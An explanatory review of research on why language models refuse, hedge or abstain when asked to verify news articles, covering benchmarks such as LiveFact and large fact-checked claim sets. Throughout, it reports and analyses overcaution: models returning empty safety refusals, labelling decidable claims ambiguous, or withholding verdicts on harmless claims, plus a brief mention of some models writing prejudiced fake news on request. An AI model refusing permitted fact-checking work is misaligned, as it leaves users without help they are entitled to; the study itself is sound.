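# Why Aligned Language Models Refuse to Verify News Articles, and Whether This Is a General Fact-Checking Failure

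## What it means to verify a news article, and to refuse

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn to produce text by training on very large collections of writing. People sometimes use these chatbots to check the news by pasting in an article and asking "Is this real?" Some models answer that the article is real or fake, while others refuse to answer.

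Suppose a user asks a model to verify an article that carries the name of a national newspaper and last Tuesday's date. The article reports that the transport minister resigned after auditors found 40 million euros missing from a port fund, and it mentions in passing that the port opened in 1987. The user's request could mean at least three things.

A user who asks a model to verify a news article may want to know whether it is authentic, meaning that it is a genuine report from the named outlet about events that happened. The user could check this by searching the newspaper's archive or calling the newsroom. The text alone can't confirm it, because a forger can copy the newspaper's masthead and house style. A mistake, such as crediting the piece to a reporter who died years ago, can expose a fake, but an article without such a mistake could be genuine or a careful forgery. A model without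 web search can therefore sometimes rule out authenticity, but it can almost never confirm it unless the article is old enough to have been in its training data.

Or the user may want to know whether the minister resigned. This is a question of veracity, which is whether the claims in a text are true, whoever published it. An article contains many claims and each needs its own evidence, such as the audit for the missing money or an official notice for the resignation. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), training leaves a model with enough world knowledge to check many claims without consulting any outside document. A model could check the port's opening year this way, but not last Tuesday's resignation. Veracity is also separate from authenticity, since a real newspaper can get the sum wrong and a forger can put a true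 story under a false masthead.

The user may also suspect that a machine wrote the article. Firm evidence of that would have to come from outside the text, from a drafting record or an admission by the publisher. Given only the text, a model can only guess based on style. Even a correct guess would not establish the article's authenticity or veracity, because a newspaper can print an accurate report drafted by software, and a person can write a hoax.

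### How training shapes the reply

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns the patterns of language from a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a base model. A base model given the minister's story and the question "Is this real?" may simply continue the story. Later training includes instruction tuning, in which developers teach the model to follow requests by showing it many requests paired with good replies and adjusting it until it produces similar replies. This tuning can greatly affect measured fact-checking. On *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of claims about recent news events, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 5% and the instruction-tuned version 50%, mainly because the base version did not return its label in the required format. The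 base version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size, still scored 61%, so not every model depends on the tuning that much.

Alignment training follows pretraining and shapes a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. It includes instruction tuning, as well as training based on ratings, in which people compare several replies to the same request and the model is trained to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers also include examples of requests that the model should turn down. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on models that decline to answer, describes work in which a small number of safety examples reduced harmful replies without loss of general ability, while an excessive number made models overly defensive. Later training can also make models less likely to decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested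 models on questions that have no definite answer and found that two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined them 24% less often, on average, than their counterparts without it.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, came out in December 2025 with a cutoff of August 2025, so the November 2025 events on which Xu and colleagues tested it came after its cutoff. This is a severe limit for news. A model without search has no record of a minister's resignation last Tuesday, and if it answers from memory, it will describe the minister as still in office. Kirichenko and colleagues call such questions "stale" and treat declining to answer as correct. Web search removes the limit when it finds something.

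### Ways of not giving a correct answer

A verdict is a definite answer such as "real", "fake", "true" or "false". Researchers tend to use a single word for all replies that don't give one. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no answer, the model lacks confidence or a reply would conflict with human values. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) counts any reply that declines as a refusal, regardless of the reason. Such broad terms are convenient for counting but much less useful for finding causes, which requires distinguishing several kinds of reply.

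In a safety refusal, the model declines because it treats the request or topic as harmful or sensitive. When asked about the minister, it might reply, "I can't help with allegations of corruption against a public official." If the request was legitimate and the model could have fulfilled it, the reply is a false refusal.

Abstention, in the narrower sense, means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. When a user asks a model without search whether the minister resigned, the best available reply is "This would have happened after my training data ends, so I can't tell whether it did."

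A hedge discusses the article without giving a verdict. For example, a model might say, "The piece quotes an auditor and gives an exact sum, as genuine reports do, but such details are easy to invent, so I would compare it with coverage from other outlets." The advice is sound, but the user still does not know whether the model thinks the story is real.

The label "not enough information" is often a judgement about the evidence, which can be right or wrong, even though it looks like abstention. It is used in tests where the model reads a fixed set of evidence and picks from a list of labels. The model might give a typical reply such as "Not enough information. Both reports describe the audit, and neither mentions a resignation." In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used 300 claims, 45 of which had "not enough information"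 as the correct label. A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) chose that label 93 times and was right 33 times. A 27-billion-parameter model from the same family chose it 151 times and was right 38 times. The larger model's definite verdicts were slightly more reliable (81% correct against 75%), but it labelled fewer claims correctly overall (156 against 186) because it withheld so many verdicts it should have given.

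A model can also give the wrong verdict, such as "Fake. The minister is still in office" when the minister has resigned. A model with an old training cutoff can state this fluently.

Some replies do not fit neatly into one of these classes. For example, "I can't verify breaking news about alleged misconduct by a public official" could be an abstention because the news is recent, or a safety refusal because it involves alleged misconduct. The reply alone is not enough to tell which. A better test is to change one feature of the request at a time, such as by asking about an equally recent football transfer or a corruption case from ten years ago.

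Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts, with document authenticity among the topics. Each set had a prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, with a nearly identical answerable twin, and a prompt that it should decline on safety grounds, with a nearly identical harmless twin. The researchers recorded the numbers that each layer of a model computes while reading a prompt, and subtracted the numbers for the twin from those for the declined prompt. Averaging the differences over all the sets gave one direction for each kind of refusal. The two directions were closely aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models they studied.

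The overlap was stronger in one direction, though. A simple classifier trained on safety refusals also sorted the knowledge cases correctly 80% to 86% of the time. One trained on the knowledge cases was right only 58% to 63% of the time on the safety cases, where guessing gives 50%. Signals specific to one reason for refusing appeared mainly in the later layers, and Son and colleagues infer that a model settles on refusing before it specifies the reason. That would help explain why refusals with different causes are worded similarly. The models were small, however, and the researchers kept only prompts on which all six behaved as intended, which probably excluded mixed cases like the minister's.

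### Counting refusals and errors

Three figures describe a system that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict. Selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are correct. Overall accuracy is the share of all items that receive a correct verdict, and it equals coverage times selective accuracy. Safety refusals, abstentions and hedges all lower coverage. Whether "not enough information" can be a correct answer depends on the test. Pavlíček and colleagues accept it as the correct label for some claims, whereas Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, always scores "uncertain" as incorrect because each claim in that test is either true or false.

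Two hypothetical systems each receive 1,000 articles. System A answers 600 and gets 540 right. System B answers all 1,000 and gets 700 right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 540 | 700 |
| Wrong verdicts | 60 | 300 |
| Refusals | 400 | 0 |
| Coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 70% |

By overall accuracy B wins easily. But B also makes five times as many wrong verdicts, and which system is better depends on how bad a refusal is compared with an error. Let a right verdict cost nothing, a wrong verdict cost 1 and a refusal cost *c*. Over the 1,000 articles, A costs 60 + 400*c* and B costs 300. A is therefore the better system whenever

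60 + 400*c* < 300, that is, whenever *c* < 0.6.

A makes 240 fewer errors than B but gives 400 refusals, so the threshold is 240 divided by 400, or 0.6. For a reader who can look the story up elsewhere in a minute, a refusal does very little harm, and A is the better choice. For an editor who has to sort all 1,000 articles by the evening, a refusal may be nearly as bad as an error, in which case B is better.

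*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this reasoning to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for trading errors against the cost of rejecting a case. Kalai and colleagues propose a version for today's benchmarks, in which the model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A refusal cost of 0.6 corresponds to a threshold of 0.4 and a penalty of two thirds of a point. With that penalty, A scores 540 − 40 and B scores 700 − 200, so both get 500, as expected at the break-even point. But nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". That sets the refusal cost *c* at 1, so a system like A will always look poor on them.

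None of this makes refusing good in itself. It pays only when it falls on items that the system would otherwise have got wrong. Yang tested a fact-checking system that could return "uncertain" on 95 claims. Its reported percentages work out at 87 right verdicts, 2 wrong ones and 6 refusals, for a selective accuracy of 97.8%. The same underlying model with ordinary web search and no option to decline got 93 right and 2 wrong. Yang describes the abstentions as a safety-oriented mechanism, but on these counts they avoided no errors relative to ordinary search, and any cost for refusing, however small, makes ordinary search the better system. (With only 95 claims, a couple of different outcomes would change the picture.)

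Published accuracy figures can leave out the claims a model didn't answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) compared five models on 61,514 claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, 73%, and also the highest share of "no verdict" replies, 43%. It gave a verdict on only 57% of the claims, so it could not have been right on 73% of the full set. The 73% must be selective accuracy, which counts only the claims the model answered.

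System A was right on 90% of the articles it answered, so its overall accuracy of 54% understates how well it tells real articles from fake ones when it gives a verdict. Neither figure shows how well it would judge the 400 articles it refused. If A declined those because they mention ministers and corruption, it may be able to judge most of them correctly, and a different wording might get it to answer. If it declined because the events came after its knowledge cutoff, pressing it for a verdict would mostly produce guesses. The counts are the same in both cases, so when a real model declines to verify news, researchers need to find out what causes the refusals and whether they show that the model is unable to check facts. Xu and colleagues, for instance, blame alignment filters and refusal thresholds for the cases in which GPT-5.2 had the evidence against a fake claim and still gave no verdict.

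## Refusals recorded in tests on news events

In LiveFact, the source of the GPT-5.2 cases, Xu and colleagues give the model evidence along with each claim. The knowledge cutoff alone therefore can't explain a missing verdict, so LiveFact is useful for finding other kinds of refusal.

### How LiveFact works

Every day in November 2025, the researchers collected trending stories from the "World" section of Google News. After removing duplicates and minor stories, they had 737 events. They then searched for coverage of each event and found 25,064 items, about 34 per event, which they sorted by date. For copyright reasons, they kept only the headline, the outlet's name and the time of publication. In the test, a model receives a list of headlines and a short background note, but not the articles.

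OpenAI's o4-mini wrote roughly six claims per event, 4,392 in all, split almost evenly between real, fake and ambiguous. It had to stick to the evidence for real claims, invent plausible details such as false numbers or quotes for fake ones, and add something hard to confirm, such as a politician's private motive, for ambiguous ones. One event in the released data, *livefact 2025 11*, is the arrest of five more suspects in the theft of the Louvre's crown jewels. A real claim reports the arrests. A fake one adds that a former curator had sold the thieves security codes for €250,000, and an ambiguous one adds that prosecutors made the arrests to deflect criticism of the museum's security. Xu and colleagues reviewed every claim themselves in at least three rounds.

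A model judges each claim three times, with the evidence cut off three days before the headline date, on that date, and three days after it. The researchers grade its answers in two modes. In Classification mode, the correct label is the final truth about the claim, whatever the evidence showed at the time. In Inference mode, the correct label is "ambiguous" whenever a human expert would not have enough evidence to decide. Suppose a newspaper correctly reports on Tuesday that a minister has resigned. For a model that has only the headlines up to the previous Saturday, the correct answer is "ambiguous" in Inference mode but "real" in Classification mode.

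The correct labels were distributed as follows:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before (Inference) | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| Headline date (Inference) | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after (Inference) | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |
| Any date (Classification) | 1,468 | 1,451 | 1,473 |

By the headline date the headlines settle most of the claims that will ever be settled, and the next three days add little.

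The prompt that Xu and colleagues print for Classification mode before the event offers "ambiguous" alongside "real" and "fake", so their description of the mode as a forced choice is a little misleading. Going by their formulas, the two modes differ only in the answer key.

### How the models scored

The researchers tested 22 models and gave full results for 18 of them in their main comparison. Each model's average combines twelve figures: its accuracy in both modes on all three dates, and the matching F1 scores, which give the three labels equal weight so that a model can't do well just by choosing the commonest one. Here are ten of the models, with all figures in per cent:

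| Model | Average | Accuracy three days before, Classification | Accuracy three days before, Inference | Accuracy on headline date, Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72 | 52 | 67 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 56 | 62 | 79 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72 | 52 | 68 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 48 | 81 | 76 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 49 | 75 | 73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 45 | 83 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61 | 44 | 78 | 65 |
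| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 56 | 45 | 24 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 41 | 79 | 50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 22 | 35 | 8 | 32 |

Xu and colleagues call a model "uncertainty aware" if it scores much better in Inference than in Classification mode before the event. This is generous to some of the models, because a high score before the event can come from a habit of withholding verdicts as well as from good judgement. A program that answered "ambiguous" to everything would score 84% in Inference mode on that date, more than any model in the table. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has the largest gap between the modes, 38 points, but labelled only half the claims correctly once the evidence had arrived.

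Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It scored 24% before the event because it kept giving definite verdicts that the headlines could not yet support. So instruction-tuned models can err in either direction on the same claims.

Most of the base models failed because they either ignored the required format, as Llama-3.1-8B did, or printed the same label every time. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B had a Classification accuracy of 33.42% on all three dates, exactly the score a model would get by answering "real" to all 4,392 claims. Even the good score of the Qwen3-8B base model is in doubt, because the paper prints the same row of figures for a Qwen3-4B model in another table. A base model that can't return a label can't be used to test whether alignment training makes models less willing to judge the news.

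Some capable models also failed to give labels. The researchers limited replies to 128 tokens, or word fragments. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, averaged under 2% because the limit cut it off before it reached a label. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased its average to 55%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 26% to 72%. Someone who saw only the first scores might have concluded that these models couldn't or wouldn't judge news claims.

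### The errors of GPT-5.2

The refusal figures come from an appendix on the errors of "frontier models", the most capable models of the time, but they cover only GPT-5.2. They are also limited to one condition, Inference mode with evidence up to the headline date, and to the 1,390 claims for which "fake" was the correct answer.

| Reply from GPT-5.2 | Claims | Share of the 1,390 | Share of the 233 errors |
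|---|---|---|---|
| "Fake" (correct) | 1,157 | 83.24% | |
| "Ambiguous" | 147 | 10.58% | 63% |
| No output | 83 | 5.97% | 36% |
| "Real" | 3 | 0.22% | 1% |

Xu and colleagues call the 83 empty outputs "safety refusals" and report them as 5.97% of the fake claims. The same outputs make up about 36% of the errors on those claims.

GPT-5.2 almost never accepted a fake claim as real. It was right on 1,157 of the 1,160 fake claims for which it gave a definite verdict. This 99.7% does not measure its general accuracy, since a model that called everything fake would score even higher on a set of fakes. Its accuracy over all 4,392 claims on that date was 76%, which implies about 1,040 errors. The breakdown omits about 810 of these, which were on real and ambiguous claims. There is no similar count for the other 21 models.

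The researchers counted a response as over-caution when GPT-5.2 labeled a fake claim "ambiguous" and as a safety refusal when it returned nothing. They give one example of each.

The example of over-caution is a claim that a senior US diplomat angered Israeli ministers by demanding, in private talks at the White House, that Israel free 200 Palestinian security prisoners as part of the Gaza truce. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous", on the grounds that the coverage dealt with negotiations and the return of hostages and bodies and did not clearly support the claim. Xu and colleagues count this as an error. They write that the evidence, including "official minutes", explicitly contradicts the claim.

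The evidence in *livefact 2025 11* for this event is 28 headlines with their outlets and dates, which are unlikely to report what was said in a private meeting. The background note didn't help either, because it named Joe Biden's administration as the current one in November 2025. Another claim about the same event, correctly labeled "ambiguous", is that a US envoy arrived at the Gaza border at dawn on a Tuesday and demanded biometric confirmation of every returned body. Both claims go beyond the headlines, and their labels differ largely because o4-mini wrote them under different instructions. When writing fakes, it was allowed to make up details that the evidence didn't support, even if the evidence didn't contradict them. "Ambiguous" therefore seems a reasonable answer to the prisoner claim, and some of the other 146 cases of over-caution may be reasonable too.

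In the refusal example, GPT-5.2 returned an empty string in response to a made-up claim about military action and political figures in a conflict zone. The researchers describe the claim but don't quote it. They explain that sensitive words in it, such as the names of conflict zones and political leaders, triggered the model's safety guardrails and stopped it from replying.

The researchers' explanation may well be right, but they report no test of it. An empty string contains no explanation, so they inferred the cause from the topic. The topic alone can't account for the refusals, because the prisoner claim also concerns a war, a foreign government and secret diplomacy, and GPT-5.2 answered it at length. To show that the topic matters at all, the researchers would need to compare the 83 claims with the 1,307 fake ones that did get a label. If the 83 were no more likely to mention wars and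 leaders, that would count against the explanation.

LiveFact includes a second version of each claim and its evidence that could test the explanation more directly. To find out whether models have memorised the news, Xu and colleagues replace the names of people, places and organisations with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". GPT-5.2 should answer many more of the 83 claims in this version if famous names cause the empty outputs, but should still return nothing for most of them if the cause is descriptions of violence. However, the researchers report results on the renamed claims for only three models, all open models from the Qwen and Llama families.

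A technical fault could also explain the empty outputs. The length limit had already kept other models from producing labels, and the researchers do not report rerunning the 83 requests, with the same limit or a higher one, to see whether the outputs stayed empty.

The figures also come from a single month. Xu and colleagues repeated the main test on 4,222 claims from December 2025 and found a similar pattern of scores, but none of the eight models in that round came from OpenAI. A later release of the benchmark, *livefact 2026 02*, covers claims for February 2026, so repeating the error count on newer events would be fairly easy.

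### Checking claims in machine-written news

Models withhold verdicts far more often when they have no evidence to read. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) used GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM-4 to write 92 news stories from prompts with errors built in. In one story, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020, rejoined the Lakers, and another gave the wrong date for a tennis final. The researchers split the stories by hand into 1,337 separate claims, then asked the models whether each story and each claim was accurate or false. They counted replies without a verdict as "no assessment", separately from wrong answers.

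Replies without an assessment were fairly rare for whole stories but very common for single claims. Of the 47 stories GPT-4o had written, GPT-4o itself gave no assessment of 2, GLM-4 of 1, and the older GPT-4 Turbo of 10. The difference is probably because a model can reject a story that contains one glaring impossibility, while checking a claim about who spoke at a town meeting requires knowledge of that meeting.

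The next table shows the claims. When comparing local and national news, Yao and colleagues count three kinds of failure together: no assessment, a wrong verdict, and a right verdict with faulty reasoning. They do not give separate local and national figures for the "no assessment" replies.

| Story written by | Claims checked by | No assessment | All failures, national news | All failures, local news |
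|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 315 of 697 (45%) | 193 of 496 (39%) | 160 of 201 (80%) |
| GPT-4o | GLM-4 | 400 of 697 (57%) | 252 of 496 (51%) | 173 of 201 (86%) |
| GLM-4 | GPT-4o | 225 of 640 (35%) | 143 of 462 (31%) | 133 of 178 (75%) |
| GLM-4 | GLM-4 | 286 of 640 (45%) | 194 of 462 (42%) | 131 of 178 (74%) |

The totals still allow an estimate for "no assessment" alone. In the first row, GPT-4o failed on 353 claims, of which 315 were missing assessments and 38 were other kinds of failure. Even if all 38 concerned local news, GPT-4o would have given no assessment on 122 of the 201 local claims, or 61%. For national news, the figure is at most 193 of 496, or 39%. By the same arithmetic, the rate is also higher for local news in the other three rows.

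The pattern fits a lack of knowledge much better than avoidance of sensitive topics. One typical claim that received no verdict was that a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, on July 15, 2024, was expected to draw a large crowd. Although the topic was harmless, the model replied that it could not provide real-time or future event information and suggested checking local listings. The reply was also slightly off, since the prompt gave the date as August 1, 2024, after the event would have ended. GPT-4o gave no assessment on 18 of the 165 true claims from its own stories (11%), compared with 297 of the 532 false ones (56%). Yao and colleagues suggest that true claims, like national news, are more likely to appear in the training data.

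GPT-4o then received search results for the 697 claims from its own stories. Missing assessments fell from 315 to 112. Fully correct answers rose from 344 to 482, but wrong verdicts also rose, from 33 to 92. By the previous section's measures, coverage rose from 55% to 84%, while selective accuracy fell from 91% to 84%. GPT-4o did worse on the 165 true claims with search. It had been right about 143 of them, and was now right, with sound reasoning, about only 111.

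The search found nothing for 114 of the claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues think the empty list of results led it to guess that the claim was false. The guess was usually right, as one would expect in a set where three quarters of the claims are false. At least some verdicts therefore followed a change in the prompt that added no evidence, so a model's "I cannot verify this" evidently does not depend only on what it knows.

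### Writing fake news and detecting it

An earlier test allows a rough comparison between models' safety training and their willingness to judge news. Sallami, Chang and Aïmeur (2024), in *From Deception to Detection*, asked seven models to write fake news supporting prejudiced opinions, such as the claim that poor people are lazy. GPT-4 and Google's Gemma-1.1 refused every time. Phi-3 and Llama-3 refused only some requests. Mistral, Zephyr-orpo and C4AI Command R+ fulfilled every request.

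The researchers also gave the models recent headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes and asked whether each was likely to be real or fake. They report no outright refusals, but several models gave inconclusive answers. Mistral did so for 86% of the fake headlines and 57% of the real ones, and GPT-4 for 57% of each. Llama-3 and Zephyr-orpo always gave a verdict.

A general reluctance to engage with fake news doesn't seem to explain the missing verdicts, because the models that refused to write it weren't always the least likely to judge it. GPT-4 fits that explanation, but Gemma-1.1 and Mistral don't. Gemma-1.1 refused every writing request but gave a verdict on nearly every headline, labelling all the fake ones and most of the real ones as fake. Mistral wrote fake news freely but was the least likely to say what was fake. Seven models are too few to settle this, and the figures are rough.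 For some models, the shares of correct, incorrect and inconclusive answers add up to more than 100%. All the percentages are also multiples of one fourteenth, which doesn't match the 30 fake and 20 real headlines that Sallami and colleagues say they collected.

The researchers also asked for a plain yes or no on a second set of articles, all fake news written by the models themselves. Some replies were still "potentially" or "not necessarily", which the researchers counted as yes and no. GPT-4 now identified almost all the fakes, so its inconclusive answers on the headlines did not reflect a general inability or unwillingness to call something fake. But the articles had changed along with the question, and the set included no real articles, so the test could not show whether GPT-4 had become too quick to say "fake".

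These counts show that models withhold verdicts on news, and how often they do so with a given prompt and set of claims. GPT-5.2 returned nothing for 6% of LiveFact's fake claims, and GLM-4 gave no assessment on 57% of the claims in GPT-4o's stories. The two rates can't be compared as measures of caution, because one model was given headlines and the other had only its memory. The counts also don't show why a verdict is missing, because all three groups of researchers sorted replies only by form.

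## Refusals across large sets of fact-checked claims

When a model gives no verdict on a whole article, any claim in it could be the cause. Single claims are easier to study, and professional fact-checkers have published ratings for many thousands of them. Researchers can therefore count how often a model withholds a verdict on a claim, and how often its verdicts are correct.

The main test of this kind is *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, which uses 61,514 claims in 30 languages from 2007 to 2024. The researchers left out claims that make no sense without a picture or video. They also reduced the fact-checkers' many ratings to two, so "misleading" counts as false. Each model received the claims in batches and had to return only a label for each one: "true", "false", or "no verdict" if it could not reach one.

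The researchers call the share of "no verdict" labels a refusal rate. But the prompt offered that label, and the label alone doesn't show why a model returned it. Some of these labels are fair objections to the claim. For example, all five models returned "no verdict" for an Italian item that translates as "How much Italy and Europe spend on immigration". Fact-checkers had rated it mostly true, but "no verdict" seems the only sensible answer because the headline doesn't assert anything.

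### The rates for five models

The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the first two if the published accuracy figures exclude missing verdicts for every model, as they must for GPT-4o.

| Model | No verdict | Selective accuracy | Right, share of all claims | Wrong, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 73% | 42% | 15% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37% | 53% | 34% | 30% |
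| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 55% | 41% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17% | 69% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 64% | 57% | 32% |

GPT-4o had the highest selective accuracy and the lowest coverage. It labelled fewer claims correctly than GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, but made far fewer errors. On these figures, GPT-4o is the better choice only if a refusal does less than about 39% of the harm of a wrong verdict.

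Mixtral withheld nearly as many verdicts as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models and Mixtral was the least accurate, with barely half of its verdicts correct. These results therefore don't show that models decline more as they get better.

GPT-4o's 73% against GPT-3.5's 69% does not by itself show that GPT-4o knows more, because the two models answered different claims. GPT-4o may have skipped the hard ones, as the six sample claims that the paper prints with every model's label suggest. GPT-4o gave a verdict on only one, the widely debunked claim that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and so came from a laboratory. It withheld a verdict on the Italian headline and on claims about Turkey's growth under single-party governments, Serbian farm exports in early 2011, welfare payments in São Paulo, and a supermarket chain's coupons in Indonesia. On the last four claims,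 the other models gave 15 verdicts, of which 13 were wrong. Six examples prove little, but GPT-4o judged the claim about a pandemic conspiracy and not the one about coupons, which is the opposite of what a filter for sensitive topics would do.

Across the full set of claims, the models seem less selective about when they withheld a verdict. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims into those stated as facts and those expressed as opinions, though the distinction is loose because it put the HIV claim with the opinions. All five models were less accurate on claims stated as facts. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 65% on those and 79% on opinions. If the models withheld verdicts whenever they were likely to be wrong, they should have done so more often on claims stated as facts, but the researchers found no consistent relation between claim type and the "no verdict" rate.

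The rate also varied between languages. The paper shows this only in a chart, but it gives some error rates for GPT-3.5, which ranged from 12.5% in Dutch and 17% in German to 46% in Arabic and 50% in Serbian.

A small result in the supplement may matter more for the alignment explanation. The researchers ran a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B on their own server and also ran the model through an online service. The local copy withheld far fewer verdicts and was slightly less accurate, which they attribute to the compression and differences in setup. However, the paper lists the local copy as "Meta-Llama-3.1-8B", Meta's name for the base version, which has had no instruction tuning or alignment training. If the name isn't just shorthand and they did run the base version, the missing training could explain part of the difference.

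### Claims from after the knowledge cutoff

GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and most of the claims are older than that. Its accuracy was 72.6% on claims from before the cutoff, 80.5% on later ones and 73.3% overall. These figures imply that about 9% of the claims it answered were from after the cutoff. The cutoff can therefore explain only a small part of the 43%.

The training cutoff does have some effect on refusals. The researchers collected 3,033 further claims from August 2024 to February 2025, after the cutoff of every model whose cutoff is public. On these claims, GPT-4o's "no verdict" rate rose from 43.0% to 51.6%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 16.6% to 34.7%. The rates for the open models stayed about the same.

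Some recent claims concern old facts, so the researchers had GPT-4o pick out the ones about events after the cutoff. It found 1,970 and gave a verdict on 917 of them, declining the other 53%. The totals imply that it also declined about 48% of the remaining 1,063 recent claims, a surprisingly small difference given that it could in principle have judged these from older knowledge.

GPT-4o's verdicts on later events were also right 83.5% of the time. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model with material from after the official cutoff, or that the model may be relying on style and plausibility. Relying on style could often produce the right verdict on claims that fact-checkers have selected, since most of those are false. So neither a verdict nor a "no verdict" from GPT-4o proves whether it had information about the event.

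### Newer tests

All five models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the closest replication, used 5,000 claims in 47 languages, but most of its nine models are even older. Most of the prompts added a question such as "Is this true?" to the claim, and human readers sorted the replies into "true", "false" and "other". Any reply with a "probably" in it went into "other", so the count of missing verdicts includes hedges that the label-only test could not record.

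GPT-4o showed the same pattern, but more extreme. Up to 89% of its verdicts were correct, but its coverage fell below 40%. Llama-2 7B, a much smaller model, gave a verdict on up to 88% of the claims and was right on about 60% of those. GPT-4o was still more accurate when Qazi and colleagues compared the models only on claims that all of them had judged, so skipping hard claims doesn't fully explain its advantage. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a verdict only 27% of the time and was right on 81% of those claims, while Llama-2 7B gave a verdict 82% of the time and was right on 63% of those.

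The larger models' coverage was also 22% to 28% lower for claims about the Global South than for claims about the Global North, while that of the two smallest Llama models was about 12% lower. The researchers suspect that training data contain less about the South. That would fit with models abstaining for lack of knowledge rather than for safety, since a claim about Argentine sugar consumption is not obviously more dangerous than one about French sugar consumption.

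Qazi and colleagues treat coverage as a measure of a model's confidence and compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves. This measure is valid only if every "other" reply reflects doubt. A model trained to avoid political verdicts would score as unconfident even if its confidence were high.

The one exception was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which gave a verdict on 72% of the claims and was right on 84% of those. High accuracy therefore does not require low coverage, at least with the detailed fact-checker's instructions, which were the only prompt o1-preview received.

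*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) addresses part of the question with ten newer models, which judged claims using a fixed set of evidence. As in the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, larger models (27 billion and 122 billion parameters) abstained on more of the decidable claims than one with 9 billion. The larger models seem to have been stricter about what they could infer from the evidence. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models were given the relevant passage.

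*HALLMARK* (2026) measured abstention before and after the cutoff for four recent models, though on citations to research papers and not on news. This is close to asking about authenticity, since the model has to decide whether a cited paper is genuine. The prompt included a cautionary reminder, and the models answered "uncertain" at these rates:

| Model | Papers from before the cutoff | Papers from after the cutoff |
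|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.3% | 99.8% |

All four models answered "uncertain" more often for new papers, as they should. But their rates for old papers ranged from under 1% to 95%, which is much too wide a range for differences in knowledge to explain. For GPT-5.1 and Qwen3, nearly all of the uncertainty about old papers appeared only when the prompt included the reminder. How readily a model answers "uncertain" seems to depend partly on a tendency specific to that model, which could well come from its later training.

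Current models can also give a verdict on almost every claim if the task requires one. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking company Lenz, five leading models rated 1,000 claims from users on a five-point scale from true to false. All five returned a usable verdict on 997 of them. The scale had no "no verdict" option, although a model in doubt could choose the middle rating. Accuracy tests such as the one on PolitiFact claims in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also required a verdict, with models having to choose one of six ratings.

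### Fabrications with and without a published fact-check

If models hedge because they lack evidence, they should hedge less once someone has published the evidence. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* reports a relevant audit of four frontier models. The researchers used 63 fabrications from eight documented influence operations, which are covert campaigns to spread false stories, and collected 2,268 responses, or nine per model for each fabrication.

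The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of responses and repeated it as true in 3%. The other 16% would have left a user unable to tell whether the story was true. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked the story, the models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% when none had.

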